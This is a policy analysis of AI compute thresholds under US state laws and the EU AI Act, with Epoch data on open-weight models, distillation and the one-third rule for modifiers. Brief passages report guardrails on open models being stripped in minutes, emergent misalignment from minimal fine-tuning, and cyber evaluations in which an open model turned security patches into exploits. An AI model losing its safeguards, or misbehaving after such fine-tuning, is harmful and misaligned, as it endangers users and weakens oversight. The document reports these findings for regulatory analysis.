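Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two. The main addition is an annual independent third-party audit of large developers. The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the text, requires large developers to file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027 and, from 2028, to publish safety frameworks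 and hire auditors (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The bill also requires them to keep each audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. It is hard to say when the five years would begin for an open-weight model, because copies may stay in use indefinitely.

| Bill or law | Compute test | Revenue or cost test | Later fine-tuning | Open weights | Date of effect |
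|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Over 10^26 | Training computation over $100 million | Separate test: at least 3 × 10^25 and over $10 million | No exemption; shutdown duty limited to copies the developer controls | None; vetoed 29 September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Counts | No separate provision | 1 January 2026 |
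| RAISE Act, New York | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Counts | No separate provision | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Counts | No separate provision | Disclosure statements from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

### Whether federal law displaces the state laws

Trump has tried to stop the states from regulating AI separately. In his order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The states have kept legislating in the meantime. New York signed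 its amendment three months after the order, and Illinois passed its law after that. At the Illinois signing, Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass similar legislation, Capitol News Illinois reported.

New York and Illinois have also prepared for a federal law that would leave theirs in force. Each lets a developer satisfy the state's incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent. In the engrossed Illinois bill, the federal standard would also have to require independent audits.

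The federal executive no longer relies on 10^26. According to the text in the Federal Register, Trump's June 2026 order uses a classified test of cyber capabilities and lets the Director of the National Security Agency set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The order's review is voluntary, so an open-weight developer could have its model examined before publication or decline.

### An open model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP

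Suppose an American start-up with no large parent company had revenue of $200 million in 2026. It trains a language model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $140 million in compute by Heim and Koessler's estimate, and publishes the weights under the MIT licence in March 2027.

The model is above the line in all three states, so the start-up is a frontier developer, though not a large one because its revenue is below $500 million. By the day it posts the weights, it must publish a transparency report with its website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. A decent model card, the page describing a model that developers usually publish with it, contains nearly all of this, and New York expressly accepts one. The report does not have to mention dangerous capabilities.

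The start-up must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to write a safety framework, publish a risk assessment, file a disclosure statement or hire an auditor.

Even the start-up's few duties are hard to enforce. New York's civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply only to *large* frontier developers, and the penalty sections in California and Illinois are limited in the same way. If the start-up published its weights without a transparency report, it would be violating the law, but a state attorney general would have to find a remedy outside these penalty sections.

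The other American measures would have treated the same release differently. The 2023 order would have required the start-up to report to the federal government, whatever its revenue, and then left it free to publish the model. The export rule would not have controlled the weights once they were public. SB 1047 would have covered the model because training cost more than $100 million, and would have forbidden its release if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If the start-up places the model on the EU market, the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk because its training compute is twenty times the EU threshold, and EU law has no revenue test that would exempt the start-up from the resulting duties.

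The revenue test is a poor fit for open weights. A hosted model that reaches millions of people usually brings in money, so its provider's revenue is a rough indicator of how many people depend on it. An open model can reach as many people through free downloads and other companies' servers while its developer earns almost nothing. Those companies are not frontier developers, so there could be nobody responsible for the heavier duties on a widely used model above 10^26. The case for sparing small firms the cost of frameworks and audits is weak for a firm that has spent $140 million on a single training run.

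The start-up's position could also change after the release. The states count revenue from the preceding calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. If the start-up's paid services bring in $600 million during 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in 2028 and must publish a framework that applies to its frontier models. The framework would apparently have to cover the model released in March 2027, though it would come too late to affect that release.

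## Which open models the thresholds catch and miss

The start-up's model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP is hypothetical. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 and trained using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, still has the largest well-documented training run of any open-weight model. Most of the stronger open models released since then apparently used less than the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold catches a few models that are now old and fairly weak but misses many newer, better ones.

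### The leading open models since 2024

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates how much compute developers used to train them. It also scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. On the scale as it stood in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023 scores 126, and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150.

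Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels each compute estimate by how far off it might be. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. Even the "Confident" margin is much wider than the 30% the European Commission allows providers.

| Open-weight model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Margin | Side of the lines, on the best estimate | ECI |
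|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Factor of 3 | Above 10^25, below 10^26 | 129 |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Factor of 10 | Above 10^25, below 10^26 | 128 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | Factor of 3 | Below both | 129 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10^23 | Factor of 3 | Below both | 131 |
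| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Factor of 3 | Below both | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Factor of 3 | Below both | 140 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | Factor of 10 | Below both | 133 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Factor of 3 | Below both | 141 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, July version (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Factor of 10 | Below both | 146 |
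| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Factor of 3 | Below both | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Factor of 10 | Below both | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | Factor of 10 | Below both | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Factor of 10 | Below both | 148 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | – | – | Unknown | 147 |
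| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (Alibaba) | February 2026 | 1.9–9.2 × 10^24 | No confirmed token count | Probably below both | 146 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | April 2026 | – | – | Unknown | 152 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Factor of 10 | Below both, by 3% | – |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | – | – | Unknown | – |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2026 | – | – | Unknown | – |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 2026 | – | – | Unknown | – |

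The range for Qwen3.5 comes from the plausible token counts tried earlier, and its score is for the version that Alibaba hosts. A dash marks a figure missing from Epoch's May 2026 data, which predates the last three models.

None of the estimates reaches 10^26, so the laws in California, New York and Illinois do not appear to apply to any of these models yet. Two of the estimates exceed the EU threshold of 10^25. One of these is for Mistral Large 2, which might actually fall below the threshold, since Epoch inferred its figure from an earlier Mistral model, details of the company's chips, and benchmark scores. The estimate for Qwen2.5-72B is under the threshold, but the true figure might be over it. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Phi-4 would stay under 10^25 even at three times their estimates, although V3 only barely.

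DeepSeek-V4-Pro is too close to the EU threshold for outsiders to tell whether it crosses it, though DeepSeek presumably has the records to settle the question. If Epoch's figure covers only pre-training, the model would cross the threshold if later training and private synthetic data added a little over 3% more compute. If later training took 20% of the total, as in the estimate for DeepSeek's R1, V4-Pro would reach 1.2 × 10^25.

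The most downloaded open models are much smaller than these. According to the Interconnects newsletter article *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Alibaba's five most downloaded Qwen3 models in December 2025 had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Together they drew more downloads than all the tracked models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. Downloads are a noisy measure, because Hugging Face counts every web request for a model's files. Still, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the EU threshold, so a compute threshold this high does not identify the models with the most users.

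### Epoch's count of large models

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models, open and hosted, that it believed took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Another 22 were probably below that threshold, but Epoch could not rule them out.

Epoch looked for candidates in recent releases from the leading laboratories, at the top of benchmark rankings, and among the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It reviewed every recent release from seven developers with enough chips for such a run, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company ByteDance. It left out fine-tuned versions of models already on the list.

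Epoch calculated a model's training compute from its size and amount of training data, or from the chips and training time, when the developer had published these. Otherwise, it often estimated compute from benchmark scores, using a curve for each benchmark fitted to models whose compute it knew. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Qwen2.5-72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the real figure, which put the model above the EU threshold when it is actually below it. Only nine of the 33 entries have Epoch's "high-precision" label, and ten are speculative.

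Epoch's list does not separate open models from hosted ones, but its newer table marks Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 as open-weight. Nvidia also published the weights of Nemotron-4 340B (1.8 × 10^25), and xAI published those of Grok-2 (3.0 × 10^25) in August 2025, after Epoch had compiled the list. At least four of the 33 models are therefore open-weight, and all four first appeared in 2024. Llama 4 Behemoth (an estimated 5.2 × 10^25) might have been a fifth, but Meta was still training it at the time of the count. According to Interconnects, Meta had stopped updating Llama by the start of 2026.

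Only two estimates on the 2025 list are above 10^26, those for xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the one for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch's May 2026 table also lists Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 above that level. All four are hosted models. Such counts are uncertain. For example, Epoch raised its estimate for GPT-4.5 from 6.4 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^26, which moved the model above the US threshold.

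The count of 33 is out of date. According to Epoch, developers announced about two models a month above 10^25 FLOP during 2024. If that pace had merely held, the total would have been around 65 by October 2026.

### The forecast and the count so far

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected how many notable models would pass 10^26 FLOP. A model counts as notable if, for example, it was highly cited, widely used or the best at something when it appeared.

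Epoch first projected the size of the largest training run in each future year by multiplying expected spending on chips by the computation each dollar buys and by the length of the run. This gave growth of 4.6 times a year in the median scenario. Epoch then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest one roughly as they had been since 2010, with some adjustment for how many developers stay near the front. Finally, it projected the total number of notable models each year, drew that many from the distribution, and counted those above the threshold. Models built on the same training run count once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are a single model.

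| Scenario | Above 10^26 by 2027 | Above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | About 80 | 528 |

If the total in each scenario grew at a steady rate between those dates, the three totals at the end of 2028 would be about 33, 120 and 280. They differ largely because it is uncertain how much companies will invest and how many will keep up with the leader.

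In Epoch's median scenario, ten models would have passed 10^26 by the start of 2026. The four named above, all from 2025, are well short of ten. But the forecast covers only models whose compute Epoch can estimate, and leading developers now disclose so little that it has become hard to test. Epoch's May 2026 table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7, though at least one of them has probably passed 10^26. The shortfall therefore doesn't show that developers are training smaller models than Epoch expected.

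### A weaker model above the line and a stronger one below it

A threshold used as a filter can catch a model that does not need extra attention or miss one that does. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.2 illustrate these two errors.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2024 | December 2025 |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | Yes | No |
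| ECI score | 129 | 146 |
| Confidence interval | 126–134 | 143–152 |

DeepSeek trained V3.2 with about a ninth of the compute Meta used, and V3.2 scores 17 points higher. That is about the gap between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, released in December 2024. The two models' confidence intervals are far from overlapping. The estimate of V3.2's compute could be too low by a factor of more than two, which would put it above the threshold, but V3.2 would still be far stronger than Meta's model and have used less compute.

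Epoch notes that recent open models tend to do worse than hosted models on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Such tuning may account for some of the 17 points, but it is unlikely to account for most of them, given how well later open models have done on tests that a government institute wrote for itself, described below.

The same thing happens at the US threshold. Training Grok 3 took an estimated 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 80 times as much as training DeepSeek-V3.2, and Grok 3 scores 139.

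When Meta published Llama, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 129. Llama was level with these models, the best hosted ones, so the EU threshold would have correctly picked it out at that point. Other models then improved, and Qwen2.5-72B matched Llama's score only two months later with a fifth of the compute.

### More capability from the same computation

The thresholds miss some models because developers learn to train more efficiently. A developer might filter the training text more carefully, so that fewer operations go on text that teaches the model nothing, or switch to a mixture-of-experts design. Improvements like these lower the whole curve of loss against compute that the scaling laws describe. The developer then reaches the same loss with fewer operations, and a fixed number of FLOP produces a more capable model than it did before.

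Epoch's data allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect, by looking for a later model that scores about the same as an earlier one:

| Earlier model | Later model | Time between them | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25, ECI 126 | Qwen2-72B, 3.0 × 10^24, ECI 126 | 15 months | 7 times |
| GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25, ECI 126 | DeepSeek-V2, 1.0 × 10^24, ECI 124 | 14 months | 21 times |
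| Llama 2-70B, 8.1 × 10^23, ECI 113 | phi-3-mini, 7.5 × 10^22, ECI 117 | 9 months | 11 times |
| Llama 2-70B, 8.1 × 10^23, ECI 113 | Llama 3-8B, 7.2 × 10^23, ECI 116 | 9 months | 1.1 times |

The reductions range from almost nothing to a factor of 21. A sevenfold reduction in 15 months would mean that the compute needed for a given score halves about every five months, and the DeepSeek pair would imply a halving about every three. These rates are not industry averages, because the first three later models are among the most efficient of their time. GPT-4's figure could also be off by a factor of 10. But the efficient cases are the relevant ones for judging what a threshold can miss, since one developer with a good method is enough to put a strong model below it.

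The last pair looks weak partly because Meta trained a small model on a lot of text, which uses more training compute than necessary to reach a given score but produces a model that takes less compute to run. This approach has become common. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open models grew by a factor of 3.1 a year from 2022. By August 2025, recent models had 20 times as much data per parameter as the 2022 research on efficient training recommended. The extra training compute moves models closer to the threshold, so without it the strong open models would be even further below.

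Based on the Qwen2 comparison, a developer who stayed just under 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 could train a model as capable as one that would have needed about 7 × 10^25 FLOP with the methods behind GPT-4. That is more than three times the compute used to train GPT-4.

### Capability copied from a stronger model

Distillation is another cause. The developer sends many problems to a strong "teacher" model, which writes out its reasoning and answers. The developer discards the bad answers and trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the good ones. The student does not have to find out by trial and error which lines of reasoning work, because the teacher has already done so.

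DeepSeek published several distilled models alongside R1 in January 2025. It made them by further training existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, including one with 14 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, on R1's outputs.

Distillation takes very little compute. By the usual formula, training a 14-billion-parameter student on 10 billion tokens of the teacher's answers would take 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Generating those tokens with R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, would take about another 7.4 × 10^20. Together, these are about 0.1% of the 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch estimates for Qwen2.5-14B, a model of the same size as the student. Even if the developer discarded nine in ten answers, the total would be about 0.5%. Under the Commission's rules, the compute used to train R1 to reason does not count towards the student's total.

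It is harder to estimate how much ability a student model gains from its teacher. Epoch has no ECI score for DeepSeek's distilled models, and there is probably no single conversion rate between distillation and compute, because a student may copy its teacher well on mathematics and poorly on everything else. Phi-4, which Microsoft trained largely on synthetic text written by other models, hints that the gain can be large. It scores about the same as Llama 3.1 405B with a fortieth of the compute, though efficient training in general must explain some of that.

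Distillation can also give an open model some of the abilities of a hosted model trained with far more compute. If a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and never releases its weights, a rival that can collect enough of the model's answers could use them to pass on part of its ability to an open model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

### Computation spent when the model is used

A model can also perform better by doing more work on each problem. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token takes another forward pass, and the model can use later tokens to build on earlier steps, check them or abandon a bad approach. The user can let the model continue for longer, or have it try several times and keep an attempt that works. None of this is training, so it doesn't count towards a training-compute threshold.

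Letting a model use more tokens can improve its performance substantially. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a Lyptus Research study that measured models by their time horizon, the length of task they can manage, expressed as the time a human would need. The time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the researchers let it use ten million tokens instead of two million, with the same weights and training compute. This result covers one hosted model on one kind of task, and models gain less where they cannot distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

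Training determines how well a model can use the extra time. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further to reason, mostly with reinforcement learning. By Epoch's estimates, this took about 6% more compute (the figure Erben and colleagues cite is higher) and raised the score from 133 to 140. Part of that gain comes from the additional tokens R1 writes each time someone uses it. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 405-billion-parameter model took nearly five times the compute of the 70-billion one and scores only 3.5 points more.

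Users of an open model can get this improvement with little compute or money. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, processing 100 million tokens takes roughly 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, ignoring the extra compute for attention over long texts. Training V3 took more than 400,000 times as much compute. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that a 100-million-token run on AISI's cyber tests would cost about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The provider of a hosted model can cap how many tokens a customer uses, but nobody can do that for a downloaded copy.

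The three causes add to one another. DeepSeek-V3.2 has an efficient design, comes from a company that trains models on other models' outputs, and reasons at length before it answers. Epoch's scores do not show how many of its 17 points over Llama 3.1 come from each cause.

### How far open models trail hosted ones

By most measures, open models are close behind the leading hosted models, as one would expect if efficiency, distillation and use-time computation let open developers achieve so much with less training compute.

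Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model lagged the best model of any kind by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11 points). It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Epoch AI had earlier found a lag of three months, or about 7 points, for January 2023 to October 2025.

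Epoch's test is lenient toward open models. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated them from many random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If Epoch had required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag would have been six months. Epoch also warns that the true gap may be wider, because open models had weaker results on private benchmarks and companies do not always release their best hosted models.

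In narrower tests published in July 2026, AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks and allowed five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might solve to ones for experts with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

AISI also tested models on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. On one network, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before V4-Pro and was not the leading hosted model at the time. Overall, the best open model lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released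 between January and September 2025.

The simulated networks have no active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. There are also few of them, and AISI gives those results less weight than results from the short tasks. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The models' safeguards barely interfered with the tests. AISI declines to predict that open models will soon match the large jump in cyber ability it saw in two hosted models in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

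Other measurements fall in the same range. The Lyptus study put open models 5.7 months behind on cyber tasks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on a cyber version of Epoch's index in October 2026 and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best hosted models of six to seven months earlier. AISI's estimate of four to seven months in July and Barry's of six to seven in October do not establish that the gap is widening, because they used different tests and models and their ranges overlap.

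### A line at the frontier of 2023

GPT-4 was the first model that Epoch identified above 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at that level marked the frontier fairly well in 2023. By January 2026, Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5, which took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scores 148. That is 22 points above GPT-4 and only two below GPT-5, for which OpenAI had used perhaps ten times as much compute (a speculative figure) less than six months earlier.

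Whether this counts as a failure depends on which models the threshold is meant to identify. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. When DeepSeek released V3.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro already scored 153, seven points more, so one could argue that V3.2 lacked such capabilities and the threshold correctly excluded it. On that reading, the main error is the less serious one of still presuming that Llama 3.1 has high-impact capabilities when it no longer does, and Meta can contest that presumption.

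If open models always trail the most advanced models by four to seven months, though, they will hardly ever meet the relative standard of matching them, however capable they become. They would then stay outside the class unless they qualified through their training compute or the Commission designated them on other grounds, such as their number of users.

An absolute standard, based on what a model can do, makes more sense for a model that nobody can recall. A better model on a company's servers doesn't protect a hospital with badly secured computers from an open model, unless somebody has already used the better one to fix the hospital's software. AISI values the lag between closed and open models because it gives defenders time to prepare, but that time may help less than it seems. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, which trails the frontier by half a year, had turned published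 security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, at about $1,000 each. The result concerns one browser, but it shows that a model well behind the frontier can already be dangerous. By the absolute standard, the threshold has missed most of the important open releases since the end of 2024.

The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP may soon catch more open models. The training compute of DeepSeek's largest models rose from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to 9.7 × 10^24 in 16 months. Another threefold increase would bring the next one to about 3 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold but still well below the US threshold of 10^26. The smaller models that follow would probably fall below both thresholds. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year or less, so the abilities of an open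 model caught at 3 × 10^25 could soon reappear in one trained with far less than 10^25.

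## When someone modifies released weights

Training compute can keep growing after a developer publishes a model, because anyone who downloads the weights can train them further. Access to the weights typically allows deeper changes than a hosted service does, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025). Under the AI Act, modifying a model can create a new one, but the Act does not specify when the person who modified it (the downstream modifier) takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission's guidelines are meant to fill that gap.

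### The one-third criterion

The European Commission treats a downstream modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It takes the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. To count as a provider, the modifier must also place the result on the EU market, so someone who alters a copy for private use does not qualify.

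If ordinary further training on text updates all the same parameters, P in the formula 6 × P × D does not change, so the ratio of added to original compute is the ratio of the two token counts. The modifier therefore exceeds one third of the original compute when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. That is 5.2 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B and 12 trillion for a model trained on 36 trillion. The more text the original developer used, the more training a modifier can add before it becomes a provider.

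When a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed figure. The figure is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) otherwise. These are roughly the lowest values that a third of the original compute could take for a model above each threshold, so a modifier who lacks the information will usually face a stricter test than one who has it.

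The fraction is the same for models with systemic risk, but passing it has heavier consequences. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties. For other models, a modifier that becomes a provider must document only the modification, and the modifier's copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU also needs a representative there, unless its own release qualifies for the open-source exemption.

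None of this applies when the original provider, or someone acting on its behalf, trains the model further. Control of the weights is an important factor in deciding who made a change. Who made it can be unclear when a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through an API, but is usually obvious for a downloaded copy.

### Three cases

| Case | Original compute (FLOP) | Added compute (FLOP) | Share of original | Total (FLOP) | Is the modifier a provider under the criterion? |
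|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning of a very large model | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 0.6% | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Heavy further training of the same model | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 37% | 5.2 × 10^25 | Yes, with systemic risk |
| Further training just below the EU threshold | 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 22% | 1.1 × 10^25 | No |
| Longer training of the same model | 9 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 44% | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes, apparently with systemic risk |
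| Three modifiers in a row | 6 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 each | 25% each | 1.05 × 10^25 | None of them |

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and one third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that fine-tunes the model on 100 billion tokens uses less than a fiftieth of that third, so it has none of the duties of a model provider. It may have other duties if it builds the model into a high-risk product such as a recruitment tool. Meta remains the provider of the original model.

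A company that adds 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP of training to Meta's model must notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model and reduce its systemic risks. Meta keeps its duties for its own version. The open-source exemption would not apply to the company, because the modified model has systemic risk.

It is less clear how much of the model the company is responsible for. Recital 109 of the Act limits a modifier's obligations to the modification. The Commission applies this limit to documentation, copyright and training data, but does not mention it when discussing Article 55. A risk assessment would be of little use if it left out the abilities the model already had, so the company should probably plan to assess the whole model. The company also probably can't rely on Meta's 2027 deadline, since it would be placing a modified model on the market as a new provider.

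A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama further without becoming a provider, because that amount is just below the criterion. This is odd, since the same compute is more than enough to put a model trained from scratch above the EU threshold.

Suppose a developer publishes an open-source model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is now above the 10^25 threshold, but the second company used only 22% as much compute as the first, so under the criterion it is not a provider. The first developer has done nothing to change its own model's classification. It seems nobody has to notify the Commission or carry out the Article 55 duties for the modified model. If the first developer had done the same further training, it would have had to notify the Commission.

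The consultation draft would have prevented this. According to Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, it had an additional test that made a modifier a provider if the modification first brought the combined compute above 10^25. They supported the test because it stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by dividing development among themselves. The section on modifiers in the final version omits this test.

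This gap affects original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Below that range, a modifier has to add more than a third of the original compute to bring the total over 10^25, and so becomes a provider before the total reaches the threshold. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is inside the range. Someone could take it over the threshold by adding about 3%, but would not become a provider until they had added a third.

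If the second company adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP, it passes the one-third threshold and becomes a provider. The guidelines explicitly discuss systemic risk for modifiers only when the original model already had it, and this one did not. But the Commission's general rule counts the compute used to produce reused weights, which brings the total to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the ordinary presumption of systemic risk should apply. The company would then have to notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties, while the first developer would still need only a copyright policy and a training summary. To work out which duties it has, the company needs to know the original model's training compute, which the first developer, as an exempt open-source provider, may never have documented.

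**A chain of small changes.** In this example, training the original model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and three unrelated companies modify it in turn, each using another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The third company brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. Its share is 25% of the original model's compute, or 17% of the compute behind the version it downloaded. By either measure it is not a provider, and neither are the other two companies. The original developer has its ordinary duties for the model it released, but nobody has the Article 55 duties for the final model.

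The guidelines have no rule for adding successive modifications together, and do not specify whether the "original model" is the first release or the latest version. If it is the latest version, the allowance grows at each step, so eight successive modifiers who each added just under a third could increase total compute nearly tenfold without any of them becoming a provider. If the modifiers are working together, however, the Commission would usually treat the coordinator of their consortium as the provider. If they are acting for the first developer, their work counts as the developer's own.

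Merging makes the chain still harder to assess. A person can merge two models by averaging their weights, with almost no new training. That person probably becomes a provider if the compute used to create the second model counts as part of the modification, but not if only the new computation counts. The Commission's rule on reused weights determines the merged model's total compute, but not which figure to use for the one-third criterion.

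The Commission could still act in some of these cases, because the criterion is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. It could argue that a modifier who added 5% more compute had changed the systemic risk enough to become a provider. But it gives no example of a modifier below one third who would qualify. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes the persistent uncertainty about providers partly to the Act's lack of a clear definition of an AI model.

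### Large changes from little computation

The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes. In tests reported in May 2026, the Financial Times found that people could remove the protections on open models from Meta and Google within minutes, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Even fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on a million tokens would take only about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, about one five-millionth of the amount that would make the modifier a provider.

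Modifying a model can cause harm even when no one intends it. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives a worked example of a fine-tuned model whose rate of recommending urgent medical care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. A developer of a health product would want to know about that change however little compute the fine-tuning used. Hacker and Holweg add that even minimal fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model's behaviour worsens in ways unrelated to the purpose of the training.

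Thomson Reuters's further training of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B was a much larger project, but still cheap by the standards of model development. Chen and colleagues put the computing cost of the final run at under $450,000, which would buy roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP at the price Heim and Koessler assumed. The modified model, Thomson, averaged 78.5% on the company's tests, compared with 73.0% for the original. Its score on legal tasks that a model carries out by itself rose from 70.6% to 85.7%, and its score for political neutrality rose from 51.5% to 97.3%. These are Thomson Reuters's own results, though it ran both models through the same tests.

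The limit under the main criterion is one third of Alibaba's total compute, plausibly between 6.3 × 10^23 and 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so Thomson Reuters is probably not a provider under that criterion. If Thomson Reuters could not estimate Alibaba's compute, the limit would fall to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the company would have used almost twenty times that amount. The guidelines do not specify whether a range this wide counts as an estimate. There seems to be little reason for Thomson Reuters to have a provider's duties or not depending on the answer, since Alibaba's token count does not affect how much the model changed.

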